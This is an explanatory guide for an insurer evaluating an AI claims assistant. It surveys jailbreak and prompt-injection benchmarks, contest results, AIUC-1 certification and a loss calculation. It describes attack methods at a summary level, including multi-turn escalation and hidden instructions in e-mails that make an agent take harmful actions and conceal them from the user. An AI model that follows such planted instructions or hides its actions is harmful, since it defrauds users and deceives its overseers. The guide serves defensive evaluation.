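It is best to ask these questions before the test begins. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records.

| Question | An answer that should worry the buyer |
|---|---|
| What exactly counted as a success? | "The model didn't refuse." |
| How did you choose the goals? | "We used our standard list." |
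| Is the rate a share of tries or of goals, and how many of each were there? | One percentage, with no counts |
| What was the rate after one, ten and 100 tries? | Only the rate after one |
| How often did plain requests succeed, with the same number of tries? | "We tested only our attacks." |
| How many different ideas were behind the attempts? | A large number of attempts and no answer about ideas |
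| Could the attackers see the replies and change their approach? What was their budget? | "All the attacks came from a fixed set." |
| Who checked the judge, and how often was it wrong on this product's responses? | An accuracy figure from a different product |
| May we see the record of every attempt, including failed ones? | "We keep only the successes." |

For the second question, a standard list is a reasonable start, but someone should have compared it with the insurer's own claims about payments and policy files. On the last question, the vendor may have good reason to withhold the wording of attacks that still work. The insurer can accept a record with those passages removed, as long as it includes the order of the attempts, the judge's decision on each, and any actions the assistant took.

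If the tester can't answer most of these, the insurer should leave the percentage out of its decision. It can still consider any individual attack that succeeded and ask its own engineers to reproduce it on a test copy of the assistant.

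## What the published model comparisons can tell a buyer

Most of the same questions apply to the model comparisons that researchers, security companies and industry bodies publish. Suppose the insurer's two vendors built their claims assistants on models from different developers. A published comparison is free to read and may show that one vendor started from a much weaker model, but it can't establish which assistant is safer.

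### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues priced jailbreaks of four leading models for FAR.AI's leaderboard. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The 360 attack goals fell into five areas of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

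Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight goals per area. If it achieved at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new goals in that area, and if it achieved half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a "universal" jailbreak if it achieved at least 75% of the 72, meaning somebody could reuse it for most harmful requests in the area.

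| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The researchers calculated the first two prices by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The figures imply that they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so most of the difference in price comes from the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker would stop after finding one, so the researchers also modelled someone who tries attacks in turn and checks the promising ones on about 100 requests. They raised the estimate where the successful attacks were near-copies of one another. By this method, one jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok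 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Those ranges exclude biology, where random search found none for either model.

When no attack worked, the researchers couldn't divide by the number of successes, so they used the rule of three. They calculated the cost as if about three attacks had worked, which is the highest plausible number when none were observed. The resulting bound of $14,200 appears wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so a buyer can't use it to rank the models for which no attack worked.

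In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI said that the cost of breaking a model varied "more than a hundredfold". That figure compares a bound from the second method with the $58 from the first. When the second method is used for both, the typical difference is at least 87-fold, which is still very large. The dollar figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, or the risk that the developer closes the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone without the toolkit treat the figures as a relative measure.

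The 75% bar is harder to reach than it looks because the automated judge missed many real successes, including a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology goal would have scored only about 67% and failed to qualify. The clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be partly due to the judge's misses. This is less of a concern for the two strongest models, because people read 200 responses from their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

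The researchers sent 1,500 attacks, all static, as chat messages to models that had no tools. They left out adaptive attacks because of the cost. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a model will resist an attacker who copies known tricks, but weak evidence that it will resist a patient expert.

These results matter most to an organization that will give many people open access to a capable model, such as a university buying a general assistant for 30,000 students. The insurer could use them at most to choose between models that are otherwise equally suitable.

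### The drop from plain requests to attacks

MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that writes benchmarks, instead measures how much worse a model behaves under attack than without one. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Testers give a model hazardous requests in plain form, then repeat them using widely known jailbreaks. The same automated judge scores both sets of answers. The "resilience gap" is the share of acceptable answers to the plain requests minus the share under attack.

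Suppose one model gives acceptable answers to 95% of plain requests and 75% of requests under attack, a gap of 20 points. A second model's rates are 60% and 55%. Its gap is only five points, but it is worse in both conditions. A buyer should ask for both rates, not just the difference.

None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested scored as well under attack as without it. But the benchmark was a draft, version 0.5, meant to show that the method worked. The team tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and withheld their names, as MLCommons does for all benchmarks in development. The text requests came from a practice set that developers could already use to prepare for the test. MLCommons planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026.

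The draft doesn't name the 39 models, so a buyer can't use it to choose one. It is still relevant to a company that wants to run an open-weight model on its own servers, without a developer's filter between the model and its users. If all 39 models did worse under attack, the company should budget for its own filters. Any buyer can also use the draft's method by asking a vendor to run test requests with and without the attacks.

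### One message or a conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared how 15 commercial models responded to single messages and to attackers who could continue the conversation, as real attackers usually do after a refusal. Each model received 2,006 single messages and about 466 longer attacks, in which the attacker might rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and benefits when buyers worry about models.

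| Model | Success rate with one message | Success rate in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost identical results in the first column, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was among the four worst models in the first column and the best in conversation.

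The Amazon result should make a buyer cautious about the whole comparison. An attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after one, so extra turns shouldn't make a model safer. Yet the attack success rates for all three Amazon models were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, and Cisco does list different topics for them. By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two columns don't estimate the same quantity. Comparing models within a column is safer than relying on the change between columns.

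Small differences within the conversation column mean little either. With 466 attacks, a rate of 12% is uncertain by about three percentage points in each direction, even if the attacks were independent. Six of the 15 models scored between 11% and 14%, so a buyer can't rank them. Conley and Chang also took the success and failure labels from Cisco's data without rechecking them.

The most practical finding is that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved its failure rate in conversation. A vendor might turn reasoning off to save money or time, and a customer who knew only the model's name wouldn't know. The insurer should therefore ask each vendor for the exact model, version and reasoning setting. A more expensive model isn't necessarily safer, since the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini failed in conversation half as often as GPT-5.4.

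Cisco's figures are most useful for products that hold long conversations with the public, such as customer-service chatbots. They cover models without a vendor's instructions or filters. Conley and Chang suggest that buyers either require vendors to disclose both rates or commission a conversational test. This is good advice, even though Cisco has products to sell.

### How long an expert needs

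Government institutes employ skilled attackers who adapt to each target, so the time an attack took is more informative than a success rate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the institute had jailbroken every system it tested. One attack on safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The systems appear to be from 2025, so the exact times are probably out of date.

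The gap between five hours and ten minutes is still useful to a buyer. Developers put their strongest safeguards around the harms they fear most, and a bank or a hospital usually worries about different ones. Timm and colleagues argue that a model with weak safeguards against weapons and hacking probably has weak safeguards elsewhere too, because developers have worked hardest on those two areas. This is plausible, but strong safeguards against weapons don't show that a model's other safeguards are strong.

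The British institute's American counterpart, CAISI, also studies attacks on models, and its staff helped write the paper on the prompt-injection contest described below. The centre appears as CAISSI in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), so a buyer looking for its evaluations may need to search for both names.

### Contests with hidden instructions

Public prompt-injection contests come much closer to the insurer's problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British and American institutes and several developers. Participants planted text in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from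 the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing e-mail had to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model judged whether the final reply concealed them. The second check matters because a claims handler who sees only a normal-looking reply has no reason to investigate.

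In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on models from several developers, so changing supplier would not necessarily stop an attacker who has found one of these.

These percentages depend heavily on whether successes are divided by attempts or by submissions, because participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, and the published rates use attempts. Both measures are valid, but a vendor could make its model appear four times safer by quoting its rate per attempt beside a rival's rate per submission.

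The contest was easier than real fraud in that participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to the insurer would have to guess. But participants couldn't continue the exchange after the agent replied, which made their task harder. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks only, so the bound doesn't cover a fraudster who exchanges several messages with the claims assistant.

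The ranking is also an imperfect comparison of the models. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Ten of the 13 models ran with reasoning turned off. The scenarios covered coding and operating a computer through its screen as well as using tools, so the insurer should ask for the results on tool use alone.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time when the attack was hidden in outside material, and 7.8% of the time when a user typed it directly. This supports the insurer's decision to worry more about outsiders than about its own staff. The organisers also ran a selected set of attacks repeatedly. A single query broke a model's rules for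 20% to 60% of the goals, and with ten queries the rate approached 100% for most models.

Gray Swan repeated the newer contest in each of the first three quarters of 2026, and the harms included unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection AI. A larger contest began in October, and it offered $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The targets in the larger contest were agents with the software that surrounds them in commercial use, according to Reflection's report. These results should transfer better to a finished product, though not to the specific permissions that an insurer gives it.

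Gray Swan has a commercial interest because it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and developers pay for the prizes in contests that attack their own models. It sensibly hid the models' names from participants in the contest with 13 models. Gray Swan also produced the prompt-injection figures in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, so if a vendor sends the insurer both the card and the contest results, the contest results are not an independent check on those figures.

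### Results for newer models

As of December 2026, many of these models have successors. FAR.AI updates its public leaderboard as developers release new models, so a buyer should look there for the exact version on offer before relying on the July figures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already covers several November releases. A single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse and a 5.7% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. For biological misuse, the chances are 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

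Gray Swan's 1.4% attack success rate is consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in an earlier OpenAI model. Gray Swan counts every attempt that works, while FAR.AI counts an attack as universal only if it works on at least 75% of the goals in an area. A model could give one harmful answer in 70 attempts and still have no universal jailbreak.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of 56 models that combines a model's refusals of harmful requests with its willingness to answer harmless ones on similar subjects. Most other comparisons lack this combination, which keeps a model from ranking first by refusing everything. But the index covers only what people ask a model to write, and its designers have left malicious use of tools for a later version.

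Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight ones without filters. Both are reasonable ways to imitate an attacker. A vendor's product may behave differently from the tested model if it reaches a closed model through another company's cloud or adds a filter to an open-weight one.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on the kind of work businesses buy them to do, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It checks whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate systems, which is close to what the insurer wants to know. PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises the high success rate of its attacks, including what it describes as the only known benchmark success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Unlike a model developer, it benefits when attacks succeed, so it has reason to look for strong ones. That makes its findings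 useful to a buyer, who should still ask how often the attacks work on the chosen model.

### Where the results agree

Some developers' models did consistently well or badly in tests run by different groups. Claude models had the lowest attack success rate in the contest and in Cisco's single-message test, and the second lowest in Cisco's conversation test. FAR.AI's study found no universal jailbreaks for them. Gemini models had the highest attack success rate in the contest, the second highest in Cisco's conversation test, and the second most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's study. Because the tests differed in model versions, harms and methods, this consistency probably reflects real differences in safeguards. The contest results call for some caution, though, because Anthropic helped design the contest and its staff, unlike Google's, co-wrote the paper.

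Three groups also found that a more capable model is not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues saw only a weak relationship between capability and resistance. In the British institute's tests, differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and Cisco found the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini more resistant than GPT-5.4. Conley and Chang, however, cite a review in which more capable models scored better on many safety benchmarks, including those with static attacks. A vendor that quotes only a static benchmark may therefore be showing mostly that its model is capable.

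The sharpest disagreement is between FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreak in two of the four models it tested, and Davies, who reported that every system was jailbroken. They tested different models, and FAR.AI used fixed attacks while Davies's institute used experts who had hours to work. A buyer can reasonably expect the best current models to stop most casual attackers but still fail against some determined ones.

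### Choosing a comparison for a purchase

| Purchase | Where to start | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant for thousands of users | Timm and colleagues; Gray Swan | How it handles harms other than weapons and hacking |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's own servers | Artificial Analysis; the method of Goel and colleagues | How the chosen model performs behind the buyer's filters |
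| Customer-service chatbot | Conley and Chang | How the finished product holds up in long conversations |
| Agent that reads outsiders' text and can act | Dziemian and colleagues; PromptArmor | What its own tools and permissions allow an attacker to do |

The claims assistant belongs in the last row. If one vendor's model does much worse than the other's in prompt-injection tests, the insurer should ask that vendor for a larger test of its product or give the assistant narrower permissions. The insurer shouldn't reject the product on that basis alone, because a payment rule that doesn't depend on the model would stop a stranger from collecting money through either model.

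## Reading an AI agent certificate

Most published comparisons test models, but the insurer is buying an AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions such as paying claims. Vendors of agents can now seek a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the American start-up launched with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC planned to build insurance, audits and certification for agents together.

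Suppose the vendor of the claims assistant also sends an AIUC-1 certificate. The vendor's SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate include no tests of attacks on the assistant, and its red-team report covers only attacks made with the payment tool switched off. The new certificate could fill that gap, depending on what AIUC tested.

### What the standard covers

AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The response includes the text of the July 2026 release, which has 51 requirements in force in six domains.

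| Domain | One of its requirements | Relevance to the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Limit the agent's access to data according to its task (A003) | Leaked policy files |
| Security | Test resistance to adversarial inputs and prompt injection (B001) | Hostile e-mail |
| Safety | Test for high-risk outputs on the vendor's own list of risks (C012) | Whatever the vendor put on the list |
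| Reliability | Test tool calls for unauthorized actions (D004) | Forbidden payments |
| Accountability | Name who approves each kind of change (E004) | A new model in the product |
| Society | Guard against misuse for weapons of mass destruction (F002) | Very little |

The names of the domains can be misleading. Someone worried about forbidden payments would probably look under Security, but the test of tool calls is under Reliability. Requirement A005, on "cross-customer data exposure", seems to concern the vendor's business clients, so it would cover a leak from one insurer to another but perhaps not from one policyholder to another.

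AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". For unsafe tool calls, transaction caps are a "should", while human approval of sensitive actions is a "may". A vendor can therefore hold the certificate even if no human approves its agent's payments. Some whole requirements are also optional, including one for flagging risky outputs for human review.

### The tests, and what counts as a pass

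Six requirements call for tests at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, other risks the vendor has listed, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and tool calls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC runs its technical tests on the system in production. The tests therefore cover the product's own filters and tools, but not the insurer's configuration.

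Mindgard, which sells AI testing software, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC's attack library has more than 5,000 scenarios. It explains that this number includes many versions of the same attack, such as one prompt injection in several languages, so it overstates how many different attacks AIUC tries.

Vendors like to advertise the number of tests. KPMG (2026) announced that its product aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900, on subjects from hallucinations to prompt injection. Suppose 150 of these were independent prompt injections and none worked. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of prompt injections would be 3/150, or 2%, not the 0.3% that a reader might calculate from all 900 tests.

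None of the six testing requirements limits how many attacks may succeed. For adversarial attacks, the vendor should assign someone to fix each problem by a deadline based on its severity, so a vendor could meet the requirement while a known attack still worked. AIUC may apply a stricter threshold when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but a buyer can't assume so, and two certified agents could have very different attack success rates. AIUC advised the FSB that firms should record the acceptance criterion for each test. The insurer can reasonably ask for the criterion that AIUC applied to the claims assistant.

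According to Mindgard, the certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must continue to pass the quarterly tests to keep it. Mindgard found no published rule on what happens after a failure, such as how long the vendor has to fix the problem.

Buyers don't automatically see the results. Under AIUC-1, vendors should restrict access to the records of adversarial tests and limit public disclosure of performance figures. This is sensible because a list of working attacks would help attackers, but it also gives a reluctant vendor a respectable reason to withhold everything. Public registers are no substitute for the test results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, for example, identifies a certified vendor of sales-coaching software and describes the scheme in general terms.

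AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, which makes sense because attacks change so quickly. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, and the April one changed or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, according to CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*. A vendor certified in February met different requirements from one certified in August, so the buyer needs to know which release applied.

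Some vendors make stronger claims about their certificates than AIUC does. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for the certified voice company ElevenLabs, Limebear compares AIUC-1 to standards that let businesses deploy systems without "extensive one-off vetting". AIUC told the FSB that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. Buyers should rely on AIUC's account, which also runs against its commercial interest.

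### Who does what

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. Outside firms audit the vendor's controls. Sensiba is one of them and lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British certifier BSI describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. If a vendor says a well-known firm audited its agent, that firm probably examined documents and settings, while AIUC carried out the test attacks.

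The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC first looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, safeguards and testing, then helps the vendor close them, which can include technical changes. AIUC runs its tests next, and the audit comes last. AIUC may therefore have helped fix the product it tests and certifies.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three concerns about this arrangement. The first is that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor, as in SOC 2, and may prefer one that doesn't look too closely. Zeltser's greatest concern is that AIUC, in addition to its other roles, sells insurance that depends on the certificate. Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that this combination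 of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

A vendor's freedom to choose its auditor matters less here than in SOC 2. It can look for a lenient firm to review its policies, but not for a lenient red team, because AIUC runs the technical tests for everyone. The drawback is that no second tester is likely to catch AIUC's mistakes. AIUC itself has warned the FSB that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

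Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings, where the companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it. That model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Mindgard reports that AIUC's founders reject the analogy, but they modeled their standard partly on Moody's ratings, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

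### How much AIUC would lose

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims.

The first policy, for ElevenLabs, covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations, and traditional insurers back it. Citing media reports, Mindgard says AIUC is not a licensed insurance carrier. AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and earns a commission, while a licensed carrier issues the policy and is liable for claims. Reports have named Beazley as one such carrier. AIUC's commission may also include a bonus when claims are low.

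Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $100,000. AIUC keeps $20,000 of it and gets a further $10,000 if there are few claims. The vendor's agent then causes a covered loss of $2 million. The carrier pays the $2 million, and AIUC loses its $10,000 bonus. AIUC could also lose the carrier's trust, which might hurt it far more, because it can't sell policies without a carrier. AIUC therefore has an incentive to test carefully, but a much weaker one than "losses would hit AIUC directly" suggests. If a vendor buys the certificate without insurance, AIUC has no insurance income at stake on that agent.

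AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a more general case for insurance. It argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors have a conflict of interest, whereas compulsory liability insurance would make insurers stake their own capital on their assessment of risk. By that reasoning, the carrier's judgement is more valuable to a buyer than AIUC's. The buyer could ask the vendor which carrier covers the assistant, up to what amount, and whether the carrier saw the test results before setting its terms.

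### The partnership with the accountants

Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, had joined AIUC in October 2026 to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk involved. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

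The combination is useful because a SOC 2 report could show the insurer whether the vendor closes old accounts, while AIUC-1 could show whether anyone has tested the assistant by attacking it. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the support of the AICPA, an established professional body. Zeltser had objected that AIUC-1's claim to be a "standard" rested on AIUC's own authority. But that support doesn't separate AIUC's roles, and the AICPA is still dealing with rushed and copied reports in its own scheme. A buyer of the combined package should still ask for the attack results.

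The AICPA is separately consulting on its SOC 2 criteria. According to Umesh, the draft covers prompt manipulation, model monitoring, AI governance, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. These are all "points of focus", which guide an auditor's judgement but are not separate requirements for vendors. Vendors may adopt the new criteria early, but those that wait until the criteria take effect may have no report under them until well into 2028, so the changes won't help the insurer with this purchase.

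### Certificates for a management system

Many AI vendors will instead offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. It works much like ISO/IEC 27001. An outside certifier checks that the company has a system for assigning responsibility, assessing risks and correcting problems, but doesn't have to attack any agent. A certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to startiso's training course *Module 5*.

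Bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 face stricter rules, set out in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, quotes the standard's ban on giving a client company-specific advice as a consultancy service. Before an audit, a certifier may visit only to settle the scope and find out whether the client is ready.

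AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before certifying them, which would be hard to reconcile with ISO/IEC 42006, though AIUC isn't bound by that standard. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are properly independent of their clients, but they don't test the agent's behaviour as AIUC does. Zeltser suggests checking whether a vendor holds both certificates, which is a good idea for general confidence in the vendor. For the claim about payments, though, the insurer needs the attack results, and only AIUC-1 requires those.

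Other schemes also concentrate on controls. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes guidelines for auditing model developers, which cover governance, training data, secure development and how a model is managed over its life. HITRUST, an American organisation best known for certificates in health care, certifies the security controls around AI systems. Neither assessment replaces an attack success rate measured on the claims assistant.

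### How the insurer reads its certificate

In early December 2026, the insurer reads the vendor's AIUC-1 certificate alongside its one-page description of the deployment. Some certificates will omit some of the details below, and the insurer should ask for any that are missing.

| Line | What the vendor's documents show | What the insurer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "Claims Assistant, e-mail agent" | Did the tests include the payment tool? |
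| Version | 4.1, with no model named | Which model was it, and what changed in 4.2? |
| Dates | 2 March 2026 to 1 March 2027 | Where are the results of the three quarterly tests due since March? |
| Release of the standard | January 2026 | Has AIUC tested the assistant against the later releases? |
| Auditor | A firm the insurer doesn't know | Is it on AIUC's list of accredited auditors? |
| Optional requirements | None selected | Who sees a risky reply before it goes out? |

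The first line is the most important. Schellman says that vendors with several agents typically start by certifying those at highest risk, but the vendor could have certified an agent that only drafts replies and left out the one that makes payments. Fieldguide gives the same warning and recommends checking that the tests attacked the specific configuration in production. Zeltser treats a vague scope, such as "the agent", as a sign that the certificate probably won't cover what the buyer uses.

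The insurer should then request these documents:

- The full scope statement, with the tools, model versions and data connections that AIUC tested.
- The auditor's report, including any controls that the vendor failed or left out.
- The latest quarterly results for prompt injection and tool calls, with the number of goals, attempts and successes, and AIUC's criterion for passing.
- The vendor's list of risks. If forged payment requests aren't on it, AIUC may never have tested for them.
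- Every problem that is still open, with the name of the person responsible and the deadline.

Suppose the vendor sends all of this, and it shows that AIUC made 40 attempts in the latest test to get the assistant to misuse its payment tool, none of which succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 7%, far above the insurer's target of fewer than one goal in 1,000. Still, this is the first evidence the insurer has received on forbidden payments.

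The claims assistant is also one of the products that need a test of the buyer's own configuration, so even a perfect certificate can't replace that test. But the certificate can make it cheaper. If AIUC has already tested single e-mails in English, the insurer can spend its budget on Spanish, attachments and repeated attempts by the same sender.

Suppose instead that the vendor refuses. If it is worried about revealing attacks that still work, the insurer can accept a record that leaves out the wording of the attacks, as it would for the red-team report. The insurer can also offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or to read the results on a shared screen without keeping a copy. The vendor has much less excuse for withholding which agent AIUC tested, when, or how many attacks succeeded, because those facts would hardly help an attacker.

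If the vendor refuses to share the test results, its lawyers may be cautious or its sales team may never have seen them, so the insurer shouldn't conclude that the tests went badly. Without the results, the certificate is evidence only that the vendor adopted some controls and let outsiders test an agent. Until the insurer has run its own test, it should leave its claim about payments marked as untested and require a person's approval for every payment the assistant makes.

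## From findings to a decision, with numbers

Suppose the insurer now pays for the test it was missing. The tester sends 300 separate attacks by e-mail to the insurer's own configuration, with the payment tool connected to a dummy account, and none succeeds. The head of claims still can't decide from this result alone, because it doesn't show what the remaining risk would cost.

Most of the calculation is one multiplication:

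expected loss per year = attackers per year × chance that each succeeds × loss per success.

The buyer compares the expected yearly loss with the yearly benefit and adopts the product if the benefit is larger. An expected loss is an average over many years, so the buyer should first consider separately any outcome it couldn't accept even once.

### Outcomes to rule out first

Expected loss doesn't reflect the fact that a company that has closed can't earn the money back in later years. Suppose a leak of every customer's file would cost $300 million and close the company. If the chance of this is one in 10,000 a year, it adds only $30,000 to the expected annual loss, and a product that saves $400,000 would still look worth adopting. Some smaller outcomes, such as sending a customer's new address to a violent former partner, are also unacceptable however much the product saves.

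A fixed rule works better than an average here. The insurer adopts the assistant only if something other than the model prevents these outcomes, however large the saving. It could set the policy database to limit the assistant to a few hundred files a day, and block its access to files with protected addresses.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, give a technical reason for such rules. They use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from any agent with all three capabilities, and the claims assistant has all three. Leung and colleagues estimate that filters are about 95% accurate on known attacks, which they consider inadequate where security is critical. They regard removing one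 of the three capabilities as the only certain defence.

### Two answers from the same test

For the remaining losses, the insurer needs six inputs. All the values below are assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 50 | Fraud team |
| Tries per attacker | 20 | Fraud team |
| Money lost per success | $5,000 (two or three payments) | Accounts team |
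| Chance that a success also leaks files | 5% | Security team |
| Cost of a leak | $2 million | Lawyers |
| Saving per year | $400,000 | Head of claims, checked by finance |

The average successful attack costs the insurer $5,000 plus 5% of $2 million, or $105,000. The test found no successes in 300 attempts, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 1% per try. At that rate, an attacker with 20 tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%. Fifty such attackers would succeed about 9.1 times a year and cost the insurer about $956,000. That is more than twice the saving, so the insurer should refuse.

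An analyst could object that 1% is close to the worst rate the test leaves plausible, and that the true rate is probably lower. Suppose she starts from a uniform prior, which means that before the test she thought every success rate from zero to 100% equally likely. After n failed attempts, the chance that the next k also fail, averaged over all the rates that remain possible, is

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1).

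After 300 failed attempts, the chance that 20 more tries all fail is 301/321, or 93.8%. Each attacker then has a 6.2% chance of succeeding, which gives an expected 3.1 successes and a loss of about $327,000 a year. On this estimate, the insurer should adopt the model because it would come out $73,000 ahead.

Both calculations are correct, and the evidence doesn't settle which one to use. The upper bound is cautious by design. The average estimate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when little is known beforehand, gives a loss of only $167,000. The estimate also depends on whether the attempts were independent. If the 300 attacks were 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the uniform prior gives a loss of about $2.1 million. Even with 300 independent attempts, the analyst's own method gives a 30% chance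 that the true rate is high enough for losses to exceed the saving.

The insurer couldn't settle the matter by waiting a year, either. If the true rate were 1%, about 63% of years would pass without a leak, and in those years the insurer would lose only about $45,000 in false payments. Most of the expected loss would come from the other years, when a leak costs $2 million or more.

### Limiting the damage

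The insurer can avoid the dispute by reducing the loss from each successful attack. If it lets the assistant open only the file for the relevant claim while handling an e-mail, a leak would cost about $20,000 and the average successful attack would cost $6,000. Even at the 1% bound, the yearly loss would fall to about $54,600. Suppose the restriction also costs $60,000 a year because staff must handle claims that involve several files.

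| Version of the assistant | Yearly result at the 1% bound | Yearly result on the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Can open any file | Loses $556,000 | Gains $73,000 |
| Can open one claim's file | Gains $285,000 | Gains $321,000 |

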